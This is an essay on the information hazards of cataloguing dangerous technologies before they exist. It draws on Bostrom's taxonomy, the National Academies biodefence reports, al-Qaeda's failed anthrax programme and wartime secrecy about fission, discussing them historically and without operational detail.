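# Information hazards of cataloguing dangerous technologies before they exist

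## How can a list of real dangers do harm?

Scientific academies, defence ministries and private researchers sometimes draw up catalogues of technologies that could cause a catastrophe but that nobody has built yet. A catalogue usually includes judgements of how severe and how feasible each danger is, and what defences exist. The purpose is to prepare, because vaccines, detectors and treaties take years to put in place, and a government that waits for a weapon to appear may have no time to respond.

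A list of real dangers can do harm because attackers can read it too. When biologists warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, they had to weigh the protection a public warning would bring against the chance that it would prompt someone to make them. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and software engineers have faced similar choices.

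### True information as a hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its standard vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set false information aside because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. He also did not try to estimate how common the harms from true information are, or how they compare with its benefits.

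The term "information hazard" refers to a risk of harm, which people who borrow it often forget. *What are information hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from Convergence Analysis, points out that publishing on an invention that looks dangerous creates an information hazard even if the invention later proves harmless. Its author adds, in a reply to readers, that some information carries a real risk of harm and is still worth publishing because the benefits are larger. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not establish that anyone should keep it quiet.

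Bostrom sorted these hazards by what spreads. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create the risk. His example is the atomic bomb. A suitably prepared developer who learned that a fission reaction could power a bomb might work out the rest without further guidance. A demonstration adds to the risk by showing that the idea works. Once the United States had exploded a bomb in 1945, every other government knew that one could be built, which is very useful to know when deciding whether to fund a programme.

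A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a design or a genetic sequence. In 2013 a research group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. The group asked to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). Without the sequence, however, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins.

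An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something dangerous that people already know or could find. For example, virologists assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their method. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observed that nobody familiar with synthetic biology could have been surprised, because laboratories had already assembled far larger genomes. But most people would never have connected that earlier work with dangerous viruses without the news coverage of horsepox. Esvelt thought authors did the same thing on a small scale whenever they cited a hazard that was already public. Each citation seems nearly harmless, but together they put dangerous details within everyone's reach, so he left the references out of one paragraph of his own article.

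If attention hazards are real, "it was already public" is a weaker defence of a catalogue than it sounds.

### What a catalogue adds to scattered facts

Suppose that every entry in a catalogue comes from the open literature. What has the compiler added?

The first way a list can do harm is by narrowing an attacker's search. There are countless ways of doing harm, so he faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task" in finding the one that suits him. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand avenues, that only one fits his means, and that each takes a month to investigate. If he tries them in random order, he will need about 500 months on average. A list of ten that includes the right one cuts this to about five and a half months, even if it contains no secrets.

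A ranking shortens an enemy's search further, since he can start at the top. So, as Bostrom noted, the better analysts are at identifying their own side's greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to the enemy.

A list can also do harm through the compilation effect, in which public facts that look harmless separately can become sensitive together. Lewis and colleagues compare a misuse of biology to a puzzle, in which each piece matters less when more of the others are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find matter most. An honest catalogue entry has to explain why its author thinks the danger is feasible, and that explanation tends to bring several pieces together. If the entry also names the remaining obstacle, the reader learns which piece to look for.

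A list's judgements about defences may be its most sensitive part. Defenders need to know which dangers have no vaccine, detector or treaty, because money spent there may do the most good. Attackers want the same information because those dangers may be the hardest to stop.

A catalogue can help someone find a weapon, but making one also takes money, equipment and practical skill that cannot be learned from a text. The balance between these differs greatly between technologies. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only a large, state-like organisation could produce a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A catalogue therefore adds most to the danger where having the idea is the hard part. It adds little where counterfactual availability (how likely an actor would be to obtain the information, and how soon, if nobody disclosed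 it) is high. There is little benefit in hiding an idea from competent enemies if they will all have it by next year anyway.

### The readers

The list is meant to help defenders decide what to work on first, but defenders are a larger and less defined group than the word suggests. A hospital epidemiologist or a chemist in an unrelated field may have the countermeasure without knowing that anyone needs it, and a compiler who sends the list only to obvious recipients will miss that person. Lewis and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of secrecy, along with a greater chance that well-meaning people who haven't been warned will run into the danger by accident.

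Scientists who create something dangerous by accident are a serious worry. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. A curious scientist may learn from a catalogue what to leave alone, but may also learn what is interesting. Biology rewards people for sharing results, and a public dispute over whether a result is too dangerous to publish creates, as Lewis and colleagues put it, "perverse incentives for those seeking notoriety (or citations)".

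A rival state with a weapons laboratory has probably thought of the easier entries already, or soon will. Lewis and colleagues conclude that when the only likely enemies are few and highly sophisticated, defenders lose little by widely sharing hazards that are easy to discover. Such a state may learn more about the compilers than about the weapons, because a list of what another government fears hints, sometimes wrongly, at what that government may be researching.

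Terrorists are in nearly the opposite position. There may be many groups, most of them unsophisticated, and they might never think of even an obvious idea on their own. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. The usual evidence is a memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. But the groups that would learn the most from a list are often the least able to act on it. An entry that is useless to a small cell can be dangerous if a hostile government reads it, so a compiler cannot judge an entry without guessing who its readers will be.

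### Harm without a malicious reader

A catalogue of dangerous technologies can do harm even if nobody wants a massacre, because governments that are only trying to stay safe can race each other to build what is on the list. In Bostrom's account of military research, a leading country develops a new generation of weapons, the knowledge leaks, and its rivals catch up, so any war between them would be more destructive. He suggests that a country with overwhelming conventional superiority might be unwise to rush to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. A catalogue of weapons that do not exist yet could start a similar race if each government funds work on a listed weapon in case the other is doing so.

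Beliefs about what the other side is doing can drive such a race even when they are false. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. According to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet government set up a large programme based on the new genetic engineering at about the same time. Historians quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describe a covert American campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. How much the campaign contributed is uncertain, because the belief already existed. The case falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard because the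 information was false, but it suggests that errors in a catalogue could also do harm.

Catalogues of technologies that don't yet exist are speculative, so they are likely to contain errors. For example, some enthusiasts believed they could make a hafnium bomb by triggering the release of energy from an isomer, a hafnium nucleus in a long-lived excited state. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, budgeted $30 million over two years for the work before cutting that roughly in half, as Physics Today reported in *Conflicting results on a long-lived nuclear isomer of hafnium have wider implications*. In *The Back Page*, a column in the American Physical Society's newspaper, a former State Department official recalled in 2007 his fight to stop DARPA from wasting what he put at $40 million on "very bad science". The Federation of American Scientists describes the bomb as a purely speculative notion,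 now largely discredited.

The wasted money was the lesser worry. Proponents argued that an isomer bomb would not count as a nuclear weapon because it would use neither fission nor fusion, so governments could test it despite the test-ban treaties. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, was convinced that hafnium weapons could not work, but he still feared how the Pentagon's well-publicised plans would affect countries without nuclear weapons. People may pursue a weapon even if it is impossible to build. False entries also create what Bostrom calls an information-burying hazard, in which irrelevant material makes relevant material harder to find. A defence ministry with forty entries to read may spend only an afternoon on the one that matters.

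### Two American committees

In 2006 an American committee examined how advances in biology might lead to new weapons over the next five to ten years, in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*. The committee knew that readers might hope for a list of future threats, complete with perpetrators and timelines, but declined to write one because it thought any such list would be useful for "months, not years". RNA interference and synthetic biology had arrived unexpectedly within the previous few years, and the field was changing too quickly for any committee to make a formal risk assessment. The committee instead offered analysts a framework for thinking about new technologies as they appeared.

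The US government's register of "select agents", pathogens and toxins under special controls, shows how a list can affect a defence effort. American biodefence research concentrated heavily on the listed agents. The committee warned that information controls tied to the register would miss most of the research open to misuse that was likely to emerge over the next decade or more. It advised the government to consider the properties that make an organism or toxin threatening, and how new techniques might alter them.

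The committee refused because a list would become outdated, so its refusal is not a precedent for keeping catalogues out of public view. It recommended free and open exchange in the life sciences "to the maximum extent possible", because it thought restrictions would hamper countermeasures and were unlikely to stop a determined misuser. The members accepted that explicit recipes for making and delivering a weapon might deserve suppression, but admitted that it was hard to say what counts as a recipe. They had in mind a recent paper on the danger of botulinum toxin in the American milk supply, which some people regarded as a roadmap for an attack. The US health department had asked the journal to suppress or alter the paper, and the request made many more people aware of it. Some of its contents had already appeared in the *New York Times* six weeks earlier.

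Twelve years later a different committee did publish a ranking. The Pentagon, working with other agencies, had asked for an assessment of how engineered biology might change the threat, and the result was the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The members first drafted a framework, collected comments on it from scientists and security specialists, and revised it. They then applied it to each capability separately and compared the results. The framework has four factors:

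- how usable the technology is
- how usable the product would be as a weapon
- what skills and resources an actor would require
- how far defenders could prevent or limit the harm

The committee ranked 12 capabilities by qualitative judgement, and its chair, Michael Imperiale, called the order "just a snapshot" in The Michigan Daily's article *Michigan-led report details dangers synthetic biology*. Re-creating known viruses and making existing bacteria more dangerous ranked near the top because the technology was already usable. Using microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the human body also ranked near the top because its novelty would challenge existing countermeasures. Human gene drives, genetic changes that spread by inheritance, ranked at the bottom because an attacker would have to wait generations for them to spread.

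The committee used no classified information, so that the National Academies could share the report and a wider community could join the discussion. Denton (2018), in *NASEM Report*, describes a public briefing with questions from the room and online. The committee declined to call its work a threat assessment because it had no intelligence about who might want such weapons. It described the misuses it discussed as "neither comprehensive nor enabling" and noted that they included concepts that people regularly discuss in open meetings.

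That is a reasonable answer to data hazards and a partial one to idea hazards, but it hardly addresses attention hazards. A ranking by an eminent committee draws attention to its top entries whether or not specialists were already discussing them, and one entry in this ranking was placed where it was because the available defences were weak. However, the committee also steered attention away from human gene drives, which sound alarming but would make a poor weapon, so a public ranking can correct defenders' mistaken worries as well as create them.

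The committee answered the 2006 objection that such a list would go out of date by adding a table of the bottlenecks that held back each capability and the developments that might remove them, so that later analysts could revise the ranking without starting again. The table gives defenders warning signs to watch for, but it could also give attackers a list of problems to solve. The committee expected commercial research to solve several of those problems anyway.

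## Have public warnings drawn enemies to the weapons they described?

A memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri is the strongest evidence that public warnings can draw an enemy to a weapon. Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote it on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. He wrote that although the weapons were extremely dangerous, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The Americans had done this, he explained, by worrying aloud again and again about how easily anyone could make such weapons from common materials.

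The memo is an unusually plain account of where people who took up a weapon got the idea. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg relied on it when he argued that overheated American talk of bioterrorism had "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) argues that American scaremongering would deserve much of the blame if a terrorist group ever succeeded with a biological weapon.

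The memo was discovered by accident. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul in late 2001, needed a replacement computer and bought a used desktop and a laptop for $1,100. Thieves had taken both machines from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell, according to ArtsJournal (2004), which draws on Cullison's article in The Atlantic. The desktop held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997, and Zawahiri had been its main user.

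The memo is very probably genuine, although the computer was bought from a looter and accounts differ on whether it came from a central office or from Atef's own. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that, according to the Journal, US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. A forger would also have had to invent a great deal of tedious office correspondence. In one letter, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*, Zawahiri demands to know why a subordinate has run up a $756 mobile phone bill after declaring only $300 for communications.

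### A weapons programme for $4,000

Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt". Cullison described a proposed start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The group may have spent more later, but this was a tiny sum for a weapon that Zawahiri considered as destructive as a nuclear bomb.

Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject. He noted that a germ attack might take doctors days to detect and would be very difficult to defend against. He attached a list of further reading, mostly scientific journal articles and older books, and asked Atef to find someone who could obtain them. He also thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest course.

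The work went badly, and after several months Zawahiri dismissed an early chemical effort as "wasted effort and money". He turned to Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, for the biological work. Rauf travelled in Europe in 1999, gathered material from scientific conferences and visited a secure laboratory, but he could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. He also complained about a lack of money and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

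His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from a Californian university. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion that autumn ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested him in December.

A warning may have given al-Qaeda the idea, but it could not supply a dangerous strain, a willing expert or a working laboratory. Leitenberg calls the group's work "incompetent in the extreme".

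### How much did the warnings explain?

In the memo, Zawahiri told his colleague Atef how al-Qaeda's interest began, but he may have been wrong or had reasons to put it that way. He was asking Atef for help with a new project, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for acquiring it. The famous sentence also comes from a list of points that Zawahiri says were emphasised in the book he had just read, although "we" and "our attention" must be his own additions. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the sentence is a memory of how al-Qaeda became interested and how much is a comment on the book.

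People also disagree about which weapons he meant. Leitenberg takes "them" to be biological weapons. The journalist Peter Bergen, in a book excerpted on the website 911plus, thinks Zawahiri meant both chemical and biological weapons. If Bergen is right, Zawahiri's claim is hard to accept as it stands. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, and newspapers worldwide covered the attack. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time of the memo, later dated al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to that attack.

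Al-Qaeda may have been looking for weapons of mass destruction even earlier. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million in the 1990s for uranium in Sudan, its base until 1996. That is at least 375 times the budget of the Yogurt project. If the purchase happened as she describes, al-Qaeda wanted such a weapon without prompting from American officials, though their warnings may have persuaded it to try a cheaper kind.

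It is also uncertain which warnings Zawahiri had heard. The usual candidate is a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Some accounts say that a photograph of Cohen with the bag later turned up in Afghanistan. But Zawahiri doesn't name Cohen, and the link rests on private communications and that reported photograph. Other American officials and experts had also been repeating since about 1995 that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether.

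Cohen's figure was a gross exaggeration. A more careful estimate for more than twenty times that weight ranged from zero to 95,000 deaths, depending on the weather, the quality of the material and how the attackers released it. Officials of the period were just as careless about how easy such weapons were to make, and Zawahiri himself said the weapons caught his attention because they seemed easy to make. The harm came from an error about feasibility, which nearly every catalogue has to judge.

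The exaggeration may have done some good by leading al-Qaeda to waste time on a weapon it couldn't make. However, the officials who overstated the danger did not plan this, and they could not choose who was listening. A group with more money and better scientists might have discovered that the work was harder than the officials had suggested and carried on anyway.

### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

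The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Historians of Japan's biological weapons programme often report that the ban encouraged Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, to pursue biological weapons, because he reasoned that governments would not bother to outlaw a weapon that didn't work. With state backing, Ishii went on to run Unit 731, which killed thousands of prisoners in experiments and spread plague in Chinese cities.

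The evidence is weaker for Ishii than for Zawahiri. The usual version relies on later accounts of Ishii's thinking, whereas Zawahiri explained his own in a dated message that survives. Ishii also had other reasons to be interested in biological weapons. German agents had already infected animals with disease during the First World War, and he toured foreign laboratories himself in the late 1920s. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 then gave him staff, buildings, an army's budget and a supply of captives, which Zawahiri never had. The Protocol may have helped Ishii persuade his superiors, but he seems unlikely to have remained an ordinary army doctor without it.

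The story is still worth taking seriously because governments cannot ban a weapon by treaty without naming it, which tells everyone what they are worried about. Saying nothing doesn't avoid the problem either, because an alert enemy can learn from silence, as happened in wartime nuclear research.

### The warnings that nobody seems to have followed

If warnings reliably led to weapons programmes, several should have started in the years after 2001. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. By early 2009, according to Leitenberg, the American government had authorised $57 billion for biological prevention and defence. Senators and homeland security officials described the threat as extremely grave, and a single private foundation paid for at least fourteen conferences on it. Terrorists heard far more about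 biological weapons in those years than Zawahiri could have heard before April 1999.

Yet Leitenberg found no sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its biological work after December 2001, and no public evidence that any other international terrorist group had begun such work. This counts against the view that the warnings provoked al-Qaeda in the first place, but doesn't refute it, because a group could keep a programme secret, and intelligence services were hunting al-Qaeda hard. Still, it suggests that warnings alone do not usually start programmes.

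Public warnings may produce a lot of talk. In February 2009 Abdallah al-Nafisi, a Kuwaiti professor, appeared on Al Jazeera and imagined one brave person scattering four pounds of anthrax over the White House lawn. The image closely resembles Cohen's sugar bag, though al-Nafisi may never have heard of it.

Some groups also took up biological weapons before the alarm of the late 1990s. The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, spread salmonella in 1984 to try to influence a local election. Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders found some of their ideas in science fiction, tried to produce biological agents between 1990 and 1993. Neither group needed a warning to start, which weakens the case for treating al-Qaeda as proof that warnings cause programmes.

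### Was al-Qaeda's effort serious?

Even if the warnings attracted al-Qaeda, the harm depends on how close it came to a weapon, and experts disagree about that. Sceptics can point to a long record of failure by groups with far more resources. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, but never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the deaths were apparently caused by the explosions rather than the chlorine. The Islamic State, which at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, made only weak mustard gas.

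Terrorists who want to kill many people have usually had more success with ordinary weapons. In 2016 a man with no training from any terrorist group shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that the letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence institute for 27 years. He was already an expert on anthrax and did not need a public warning to learn about it.

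Harmouch, who runs a national security consultancy, thinks the sceptics underrate al-Qaeda, whose efforts she calls "far more advanced, global, and institutionally durable than often remembered". She says that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains, and that only the invasion stopped them. She also quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the question and considered the programme methodical and professional. In 2005 a presidential commission also judged that the biological programme had been further along than analysts had believed before the war. But the commission doubted some of the reporting behind that judgement, and Leitenberg thinks its claim about a dangerous strain was wrong.

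Harmouch credits American pressure after 2001 with preventing an attack. Pressure may well explain why the work did not resume, but not why Rauf had already failed by 2000, when al-Qaeda had a safe haven and few people were looking for its laboratories. Some of her other examples are doubtful too. She writes that an al-Qaeda-linked network built laboratories in Iraq to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, and that British police uncovered a toxin laboratory. Leitenberg calls all the accounts of ricin production in Iraq, Britain and France spurious. In the British case, a field test at a London flat appeared to detect ricin. Government scientists found none when they ran better tests within two days, but the public kept hearing about the supposed ricin for years.

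Her evidence is stronger on what al-Qaeda wants. In July 2023 Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, published a book arguing that only weapons of mass destruction could deter its enemies. Al-Qaeda's propagandists had also remarked on how COVID-19, an "invisible enemy", had pinned down armies and ruined major economies, so by then the group hardly needed an American official's warning to learn what a disease could do.

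The more serious and long-standing al-Qaeda's interest was, as Harmouch argues, the less likely it is that American warnings created it. If the warnings did create it, they seem to have led to the feeble programme that Leitenberg describes. The frightening account, in which a public warning turned a group with no interest in such weapons into one that nearly had them, depends on the strongest claims from both sides, and those claims do not fit together well.

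### What studies of imitation can measure

One memo cannot show how often publicity leads to imitation. Researchers need many events to measure that, so they have studied shootings and ordinary terrorist attacks.

Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a statistical model to American cases in which each attack raises the chance of another, with an effect that fades over time. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms raises the risk for about 13 days on average and leads to at least 0.3 further attacks. School shootings showed a similar pattern. The researchers found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths, which tend to receive only local coverage, and this fits the idea that national publicity is responsible. But they inferred the role of publicity from the timing of the attacks and did not measure coverage. Adam Lankford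 and Sara Tomek (2018), in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, examined the same period and found no more clustering than chance would produce.

In *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), Michael Jetter came closer to measuring the effect of the news. Al-Qaeda's attacks and news coverage of the group rise together, so it is hard to tell which causes the other. Jetter therefore looked at days when natural disasters elsewhere had pushed al-Qaeda off American television. He estimated that one extra minute of coverage in a half-hour news programme led to roughly one more al-Qaeda attack in the following week. His method assumes that distant disasters affect al-Qaeda's attacks only through the news, which is plausible but hard to prove.

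These results give some support to the idea of an attention hazard, but they don't transfer easily to a catalogue of weapons that nobody has built. They concern successful attacks with guns and bombs that the imitators could also get. A warning about a hypothetical weapon describes no successful attack to copy, and acting on it may take years of difficult work that most interested readers will presumably never start.

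The studies also look for effects over days or weeks, which is far too short to detect work on a new weapon. If Cohen's broadcast caught al-Qaeda's attention, seventeen months passed before Zawahiri wrote to Atef about such weapons. A catalogue that inspired one serious weapons programme in twenty years could do more harm than all the imitation these researchers have measured, and no study of this kind would detect it.

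## Can an idea be made secret before anyone has built the weapon?

The obvious alternative to issuing a warning is to keep quiet, and physicists tried this with the atomic bomb six years before anyone had built one. The effort began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that reacts releases particles that set off others, and Szilard saw that this could power a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also found secrecy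 in science alien.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and the danger became less remote. Szilard, by then in New York, took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real.

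By the end of March 1939, Szilard and a few friends had worked out a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date would prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked secrecy but had agreed to follow the majority. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly every important American physics paper, joined in.

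Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused to join the agreement. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history, the physicist Henry Smyth attributed the refusal to one letter that an American group had sent to a journal before everyone had joined. Weart found several more reasons. A news release had wrongly claimed that Americans had already announced the main French result. The French also feared losing credit and funding if they held back, and doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway.

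One French laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the secrecy plan. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the laboratory's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It convinced many physicists that the danger was real, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

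### A number and a prediction

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued into the following summer. A government committee let the American physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard withheld one of his own papers, on the design of a reactor, and began asking others to withhold theirs.

The most valuable result Szilard kept out of print may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor he wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the figure, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up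 on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may overstate its importance, because even with the right figure Germany would still have lacked the factories. The American project went on to employ more than 100,000 people, and Germany never committed anything like that.

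Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process without seeing its connection to fission, and other scientists protested, some from as far away as Britain. But in July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who worked on the German project, had much the same idea as Turner.

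Withholding the carbon figure, a data hazard, kept it from people who needed it. Turner's prediction was an idea hazard, and a capable physicist on the other side worked it out within about two months.

The Berkeley paper helped settle the argument about secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee showed the sensitive ones to a few colleagues but kept them out of print. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, American physicists were completely censoring their own fission research, without government involvement. According to APS News (2024), many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946.

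### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. The army released him from the front in 1943, according to a short profile, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

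Flerov needed no special access to notice this. During the war, TIME told its readers that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret. The US Office of Censorship took a similar risk in June 1943, when it sent a confidential note to about 13,000 newspapers asking them not to mention atomic fission, heavy water, cyclotrons and several other subjects. The note, quoted in the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017), was in effect a short list of the most important subjects, and the writer Cleve Cartmill still described an atomic bomb in a science fiction magazine the following year.

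The importance of Flerov's letter is easy to overstate, because it gave the Soviet government one more reason to believe what its spies were already reporting. Maslov had already urged military use of atomic energy in his 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing recent papers published mostly abroad. *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) reports that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, attributes Stalin's first small programme to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports.

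The silence was informative because it followed more than a year of open publication. If physicists had never published on fission, Flerov would have had no gap to notice. But they could hardly have known that fission was worth hiding until somebody had discovered it and told the others.

### Secret from birth

After the United States dropped the bomb, its government had to decide how much to explain. On 12 August 1945, six days after the attack on Hiroshima, it released Smyth's history, usually called the Smyth Report. Thousands of people who had worked on the project now knew they could talk about what was in the report, but General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. Smyth explained a good deal of physics, much of which other physicists could work out for themselves, and left out most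 of the engineering.

Even a small cut could reveal information. An early printing of the report mentioned a problem that had affected the plutonium reactors, but a later edition left it out. Soviet translators noticed the omission, which suggested to them that the problem was important.

Groves's threat relied on espionage law, which was better suited to people who leaked government secrets than to outsiders who worked things out independently. Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 by creating a legal category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, kept the category with slightly different wording. Restricted Data means all data concerning:

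- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition leaves out anything the government has declassified or removed from the category, but it makes no exception for private work. Officials have read "all data" literally, an interpretation known as the born-secret doctrine. Restricted Data is classified as soon as anyone produces it, whereas other information becomes classified only if the government owns or controls it and an official decides to classify it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, point out that Restricted Data would include a Princeton undergraduate's independent discovery. Anyone who communicates such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it that way, can face a fine and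 prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

The information is secret by default, so officials have to act to make it public. The Energy Department, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission, can declassify data once it decides that publication would not create an undue risk to national security. It needs the Pentagon's agreement if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. A leak does not declassify data, so a fact can be in a public library and still be Restricted Data. The doctrine can therefore make it a crime to discuss public information, as the encyclopedia article *Born secret* notes.

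### The H-bomb article

The doctrine's best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, thought secrecy about the hydrogen bomb mainly stifled public debate. He pieced together the principle that makes the bomb work by reading encyclopedias and other unclassified material, touring weapons plants, and interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. *The Progressive*, a political monthly published in Wisconsin, planned to run his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret".

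In March the government sued to stop the magazine. Its lawyers accepted that the science was publicly available, but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". They were asking the court to recognise the compilation effect. They also argued that the article was Restricted Data even if Morland had worked everything out without classified documents. The magazine replied that the First Amendment protected an article based on public sources.

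Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, although he did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide. He thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine, which could contribute to a nuclear war, would be much worse than wrongly restricting the press.

By suing, the government drew attention to the secret it was trying to protect and confirmed that Morland had got something right. A researcher helping the defence then found weapons reports, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped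 the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

An appeals court had heard arguments a few days earlier but never ruled. So no higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows the government to classify a private citizen's own ideas, or whether a new arrangement of public facts can be Restricted Data. Warren was a trial judge, and his temporary order does not bind other courts. The injunction delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, which suggests that Warren may have overestimated the danger.

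### A private invention

The doctrine has worked better on companies that need the government's goodwill. Silex Systems, an Australian firm, developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant can make fuel for power stations or, by enriching the uranium further, material for bombs. Arms control specialists feared that laser plants could be small enough to hide easily.

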